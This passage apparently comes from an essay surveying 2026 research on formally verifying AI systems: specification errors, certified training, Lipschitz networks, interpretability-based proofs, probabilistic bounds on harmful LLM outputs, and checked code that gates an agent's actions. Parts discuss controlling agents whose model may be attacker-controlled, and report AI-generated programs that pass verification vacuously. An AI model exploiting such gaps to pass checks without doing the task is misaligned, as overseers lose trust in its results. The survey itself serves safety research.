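The newest models translate textbook mathematics much more reliably. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of 227 university-level statements. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but both AI judges accepted the meaning of only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap was due to real errors. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% without the agent's tools, though only one of those judges graded them. That judge rejected 54 of their valid Lean statements, but a further review classed only four of these as mistranslations, less than 1% of the two models' 454 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was itself one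 of the two reviewers, although the researchers had first compared the review method with human judgements.

Software requirements often leave more unsaid than textbook theorems, which are unusually precise. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications for 581 programming contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8%, and the other leading models succeeded on 51.1% to 57.8%. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the researchers' tests caught.

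One of their examples shows how small such an error can be. A program should find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 also accepts 3, so a verifier could certify a program that gives the wrong answer. Another faulty specification assumes that the list has no repeated numbers, so a proof based on it would guarantee nothing about this list.

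A program can pass verification without any specification of what it should output. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for generating verified programs. On a set of simple coding tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% stated no condition on their output, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. Dafny had checked other properties, such as that the programs finish, but for most of them it had not proved that the answer was right.

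People also make mistakes in specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit the CLEVER benchmark and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. AI may therefore become better than people at writing specifications, especially where tests can reveal the errors. For now, writing the specification remains the main unsolved problem, according to *SWE-Proof* (2026), which attaches formal specifications to 500 real software tasks.

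As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty of writing specifications therefore explains more of the difference. For a token contract, an AI model can suggest a property missing from the specification, and a person can read it. An AI model may also recognise pedestrians very well, but its ability lies in learned weights, which a person can't read as a specification for a pedestrian detector. A proof that used that model as the specification would show only that the detector agrees with another network.

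### 2026 as a test of the cultural explanation

If the main obstacle had been that machine-learning developers didn't know about formal verification, proofs about neural networks should have advanced quickly once those developers took an interest. That interest grew sharply in 2026. Besides Cherny, Keles lists the lead developers of the coding tools Codex and Cursor among those discussing formal verification, and mentions that Google DeepMind has verified software for the messaging app Signal. Keles wrote in December 2025 that AI was making formal verification mainstream, and concluded in November 2026 that it had. These prominent developers have considerable influence over how AI companies write software, though their posts don't show what most practitioners know.

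The results described earlier show no comparable advance in proofs about trained networks. The best verifier in the 2026 competition still left many questions about very small transformers unsettled, and the certificates for GPT-2 covered changes too small to replace a single word. Claude Code helped to build the runner-up verifier, which did not extend proofs to networks of a new size. Over the same year, AI agents went from writing proofs for contest problems to writing them for 123 widely varied libraries and some of Ethereum's largest contracts.

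The most likely reason is that AI removed a shortage of labor. Experts already knew how to prove that a program is free of memory errors, but the work was too long and tedious for most programs. For a large neural network, nobody knows which intermediate statements a proof should use, and reducing the work per case does not help when a verifier may have to check an astronomical number of them.

This result counts against the idea that lack of awareness was the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence about incentives and habits, because most of the new interest is in conventional code. AI companies want to protect their software from attackers who also have AI, and they can work on that without proving anything about a network's behavior. Even a proof about the GPU code that runs a network would be about conventional software. The people who build coding tools may also not be the ones who decide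 how to design and train models.

A year is also a short time for research. Models have been good at formal proof only since late 2025, and the networks that researchers tried to verify in 2026 mostly used designs chosen long before that. A fairer test would give AI agents a budget similar to the 123-library project's and have them search for the missing intermediate statements in a large trained network. It would also let them design the network with verification in mind, as Meta's engineers did with Move.

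## Whether learned systems can be built so that they can be verified

In the earlier bank example, a property that was hard to prove in Solidity held automatically in Move, a language designed to make proofs easier. Researchers have tried four ways of making learned systems easier to verify: changing the network's training or design, using knowledge of its internals, accepting weaker guarantees, and verifying the ordinary code around it. Networks trained or designed to be easier to verify usually perform worse, whereas the Move contract did the same job as the Solidity one.

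### Training for easier proofs

Certified training penalises a network for the worst result that bound propagation cannot rule out. Suppose that for a picture of a cat and all its permitted alterations, the "cat" score lies somewhere between 1.0 and 3.0 and the "dog" score between 0.5 and 1.4. The smallest gap that these ranges allow is

$$\underline{f}_{\text{cat}}-\overline{f}_{\text{dog}}=1.0-1.4=-0.4$$

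This does not prove that "cat" always has the highest score, even when that is true. Training therefore adjusts the weights to raise the gap. Once the gap is above zero for every rival label, the same simple calculation proves that the label never changes.

The danger is that training may go too far. If a network's scores barely respond to the picture, its ranges are narrow, but it cannot tell cats from dogs. Recent methods therefore add adversarial training, which searches for an altered picture that fools the network and trains on that. The search may miss a worse alteration, so it underestimates the worst case, whereas the ranges overestimate it. The combined loss is

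$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{bounds}}$$

where the researcher chooses $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to trade accuracy against provability.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a variant with two networks of the same seven-layer design. A teacher is first trained adversarially. A student then learns to give the teacher's answers even on altered pictures, while the second part of the loss narrows the student's ranges. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove the student's answers on test pictures. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and Tiny ImageNet of photographs in 200 categories.

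| Pictures | Largest change to each pixel | Teacher correct | Student correct | Student correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

In each setting, the researchers also gave the verifier ten of the teacher's answers and up to 1,000 seconds for each, but it proved none of them. Yet in the easier CIFAR-10 test, a strong set of attacks failed to change the teacher's correct answer for 72% of pictures. The teacher is probably robust on most of these pictures, but nobody can prove it. Certified training therefore achieved its designers' aim of producing robustness that a verifier can confirm.

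Building a network so that it can be verified makes it much less accurate on all but the simplest pictures. In the harder CIFAR-10 test, the student network misclassified nearly half the unaltered pictures. Its teacher was already less accurate than ordinary networks, which classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, because it had been trained to resist attacks.

Progress on these larger changes has also been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods, old and new, and found only marginal improvement at 8/255 since the original interval method. In the figures that Melis and colleagues collected, the original method proves 35.3% of answers, half a percentage point less than their own method. Kaulen and colleagues found larger gains for smaller changes. They also point out that researchers commonly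 tune settings on the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate pictures instead, the results were always worse, so many published figures are probably too high.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach builds a limit into the network's design. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this turns an ordinary run of the network into a proof. If the winning score is ahead of the next by a margin $m$, no change to the picture smaller than

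$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the label. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\sqrt2$ is there because a change can lower the winning score and raise its rival at the same time. With $L=1$ and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and the label is safe within a distance of about 0.35.

A useful $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$, but if each of 20 layers can double a change, the product is about a million and $r$ is tiny. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, so the product is also 1, however many layers there are. They can do this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it.

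*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network of this kind with two billion weights, about 14 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. On ImageNet it labelled 57.0% of pictures correctly, and for 41.2% it also guaranteed that no change to the picture within a distance of 36/255 would alter the label. A separate version, trained for a distance of 1, labelled 41.0% correctly and guaranteed 22.4%. Each guarantee takes a single run of the network and no search, so a very large network can be easy to verify if it has the right design.

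A distance of 36/255 is small. If only one value in the picture changes, it can change by 36 brightness steps, but if all 150,528 values of a picture the size of VGG-16's input change equally, each can change by less than a tenth of a step.

The accuracy is low too. The network that won ImageNet's 2012 competition got about 60% of pictures right with its first guess, slightly more than this one. Extra size has helped unevenly. At the smaller distance, an earlier design with 86 million weights had reached 40.7% using artificially generated training pictures, so 23 times as many weights added only half a point. At the larger distance, Hu and colleagues beat an earlier design's 14.2% by eight points.

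They also could not use attention, the central part of a language model, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz limit. Their network instead shifts some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions. Attention is also hard to certify by other methods. In a small model that recognises handwritten digits, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi could certify only 1.2% of the correct answers when each pixel could change by 0.03.

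As with other robustness proofs, neither approach guarantees that the network's answer is right.

### Using an explanation of the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the intermediate statements that verifiers lack by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 tiny transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer and one attention head, and represents each number as a list of 32 values. A computer can try all of the about 17 million possible inputs. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the transformers.

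The researchers found that these networks use a simple method. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 12, 50, 7 and 49, a network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to 50 as to 49, and almost none to 12 or 7. It then copies what it attends to, so 50 gets the highest score.

This explanation allows shorter proofs. Attention computes a weighted average, so the output for four different numbers is a blend of the outputs for simpler inputs. If the network is right on every related input with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original. Checking only these simpler inputs takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input. This proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

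Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number. They take between $2^{21}$ and $2^{22}$ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70% accuracy on average. Others guarantee about 28%, and some guarantee almost nothing.

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is not exact. Each part of the network contains small numbers that the explanation leaves out, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. If each step of a calculation could be off by 10%, the result could be 1.46 times the correct value after four steps and 45 times after 40. In practice such errors largely cancel out, but a proof has to show that they must. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason that a person could understand. This would be a serious obstacle for deep networks, which have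 many layers, while the network they studied had only one.

Their guarantee covers all possible inputs, unlike a local robustness guarantee. But it concerns average accuracy, so it does not identify which answers are wrong. The task also had an exact specification, because "the largest of four numbers" can be written as a formula.

The method has since attracted interest as a way to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up projects and recommends converting an explanation into a proof, because a vague or inaccurate explanation will produce a weak guarantee. This test is useful to researchers, but its aim is more modest than proving that a large model is safe.

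### Probabilities instead of certainty

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of probabilities, so almost any answer is possible, including a harmful one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore try to bound the probability $p$ of a harmful answer to a given prompt. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model starts with a certain word one time in a thousand, and then continues harmfully one time in five, that route contributes 0.0002 to $p$. Adding up the harmful routes found so far gives

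$$p\;\ge\;\sum_{y\in H}P(y)$$

where $H$ is the set of those routes, with none counted twice. Any route that the search misses would only add to the total, so the bound is always valid.

To find harmful routes quickly, the researchers compare the model's internal values during harmful and harmless answers, then explore the routes whose values look most like those from harmful answers. This guide may be unreliable, but a poor guide only makes the search find fewer harmful answers, which weakens the proven bound without making it false.

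In one test, the team asked a Llama model with about three billion weights for software packages to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. An answer counted as harmful if it named any of three packages. Limited to 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved that $p$ is at least 4 in 100 million. Ordinary sampling with the same limit produced no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound, at 95% confidence, was 9.2%. Together, the two methods leave a range whose upper end is about two million times its lower end.

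A safety guarantee needs the upper bound, which is much harder to improve. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples without a single harmful answer, according to the researchers' statistical formula. This would cover only one prompt, and a user could word the request differently. The lower bound can help developers by proving that a model sometimes fails, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

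The bound also depends on the method used to judge which answers are harmful. A list of forbidden words is exact, but it flags an answer that names a package only to warn against it. A person or another neural network may judge better, but then the specification is no longer a formula that anyone can inspect.

A different kind of weaker guarantee comes from replacing the model with something simpler, such as a weighted automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of states, and each token it reads moves it between them with certain weights. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for answering questions about such machines. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi et al., 2026) describes how to approximate a one-layer transformer with one. The method uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to some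 length. Each cell holds the transformer's output for that combination. If the table has enough regularity, a small automaton can reproduce it.

The problem is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token beginnings, and a table that pairs them with two-token endings has more than $6\times10^{18}$ entries. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tried the method on a real transformer. Even if they could, the approximation might hide the behavior that matters most. An automaton whose probabilities are accurate to one in a thousand cannot be used to determine whether the chance of a harmful answer is one in a hundred million or zero.

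### The code around the weights

A learned system contains a lot of conventional software, which is much easier to verify. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a system for training networks, in the proof assistant Lean. Training depends on gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. A bug in the code that computes them may make the network learn less well without causing a crash, and the developer may blame the data. The team proved that Certigrad's gradients are correct on average over the random sampling used in training. They then trained a small image model with it and found that Certigrad performed comparably to TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library.

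Certigrad's theorem assumed exact numbers and relied on unverified code for basic arithmetic. More importantly, correct gradients only ensure that training runs as specified, not that it produces a good network.

After training, a model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Programs for NVIDIA's GPUs typically pass through PTX, a low-level language that NVIDIA's software translates into the chip's own instructions. Formalising PTX in Lean gives GPU programs a formal semantics, as K did for Ethereum contracts. The task is harder in one respect, because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, whereas Ethereum runs transactions one at a time. Suppose one thread adds 1 to a total of 5 while another adds 2. If both read the 5 before either writes, the total ends up as 6 or 7 instead of 8. A proof has to rule out every such ordering. The translation from PTX to the chip's instructions also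 has to be assumed correct or verified separately.

This kind of proof could show that a GPU program multiplies two matrices correctly, but not that the weights in those matrices are good.

A third target is the code that handles a language model's output. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, George Koomullil (2026), of the company Ascendr, proposes that a model should only suggest actions, in a fixed format, and that a small checked program should decide whether to carry them out. Each action $c$ has a condition $P$ that must hold before it and a condition $Q$ that must hold after it, written $\{P\}\,c\,\{Q\}$. For example, the program might allow an agent to delete a file only if the file is in a certain folder and a backup exists.

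In a test with planted unsafe actions, this program blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It did not block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. The rules were incomplete, like the ones Certora proved about Balancer, but the log showed which conditions someone would have to add to block the remaining unsafe actions.

Another of Koomullil's checks compares an answer with the documents it cites. It caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler similarity measure had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch as many contradictions. These are early results from one developer, who revised the test's hypotheses over several versions before all of them passed. A learned model judges whether a document contradicts an answer, and the Lean proof covers only the calculation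 that follows. Koomullil acknowledges this limit and does not try to prove claims such as "this diagnosis is correct".

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptocurrency has also given machine learning a technique that people easily mistake for verification of a model. The certificates that zero-knowledge virtual machines produce can show that a neural network ran correctly. A company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights $w$, which does not reveal them. Whenever it answers a request $x$ with an output $y$, it can attach a certificate that

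$$y=f_w(x)$$

for the weights with that fingerprint. The customer can check this without seeing the weights or running the network.

A certificate would expose a company that charged for its best model but secretly used a cheaper one. A regulator could also use a certificate to confirm that a hospital is using the model the regulator approved.

But the certificate does not show that the output is right or safe. The network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture would earn a valid certificate even when a pedestrian is in front of the car, because its weights do produce that output. The certificate shows only which model gave the answer. If a verifier had separately proved something useful about those weights, the certificate could show that the proof applies to the network that actually ran.

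### What the verifiable parts can carry

Whether any of this is enough depends on which properties people need to verify. Imagine an AI agent that pays a company's bills. A counter in ordinary code can ensure that it never spends more than \$10,000 a day. An engineer can prove that the payment program enforces this limit, and the proof holds whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker controls the model. The engineer can't prove in the same way that the agent never pays a fraudulent invoice, because that depends on the model recognising fraud.

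The company can move some of the second rule into code by allowing payments only to approved suppliers. This stops many frauds, but the agent can no longer pay a new supplier without asking someone, and an approved supplier can still send a false invoice. A stricter rule would prevent more fraud but make the agent less useful, and a program that blocked every payment would be easy to verify but of no use to the company.

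Optimists, including supporters of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, expect that good design can cover many of the most serious dangers with rules of this kind. This is plausible for machines with a limited set of actions, such as the DNA synthesiser with an approved list. Sceptics reply that people want advanced AI mainly for work that nobody can reduce to such rules, such as giving advice, driving in a city or doing research. A proof about the surrounding code can limit the effect of a bad medical recommendation on a computer, but it can't protect a patient who follows the recommendation.

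The other issue is how much performance people would give up for a guarantee. They might accept a slightly less accurate network if the guarantee were strong, but the best certified networks get only 40 to 60% of ImageNet pictures right, and they guarantee only that tiny changes to a picture will not alter its label. The sceptics' case would be considerably weaker if a certified network came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, or if a verified program could stop nearly all of an agent's harmful actions while letting it do its work.
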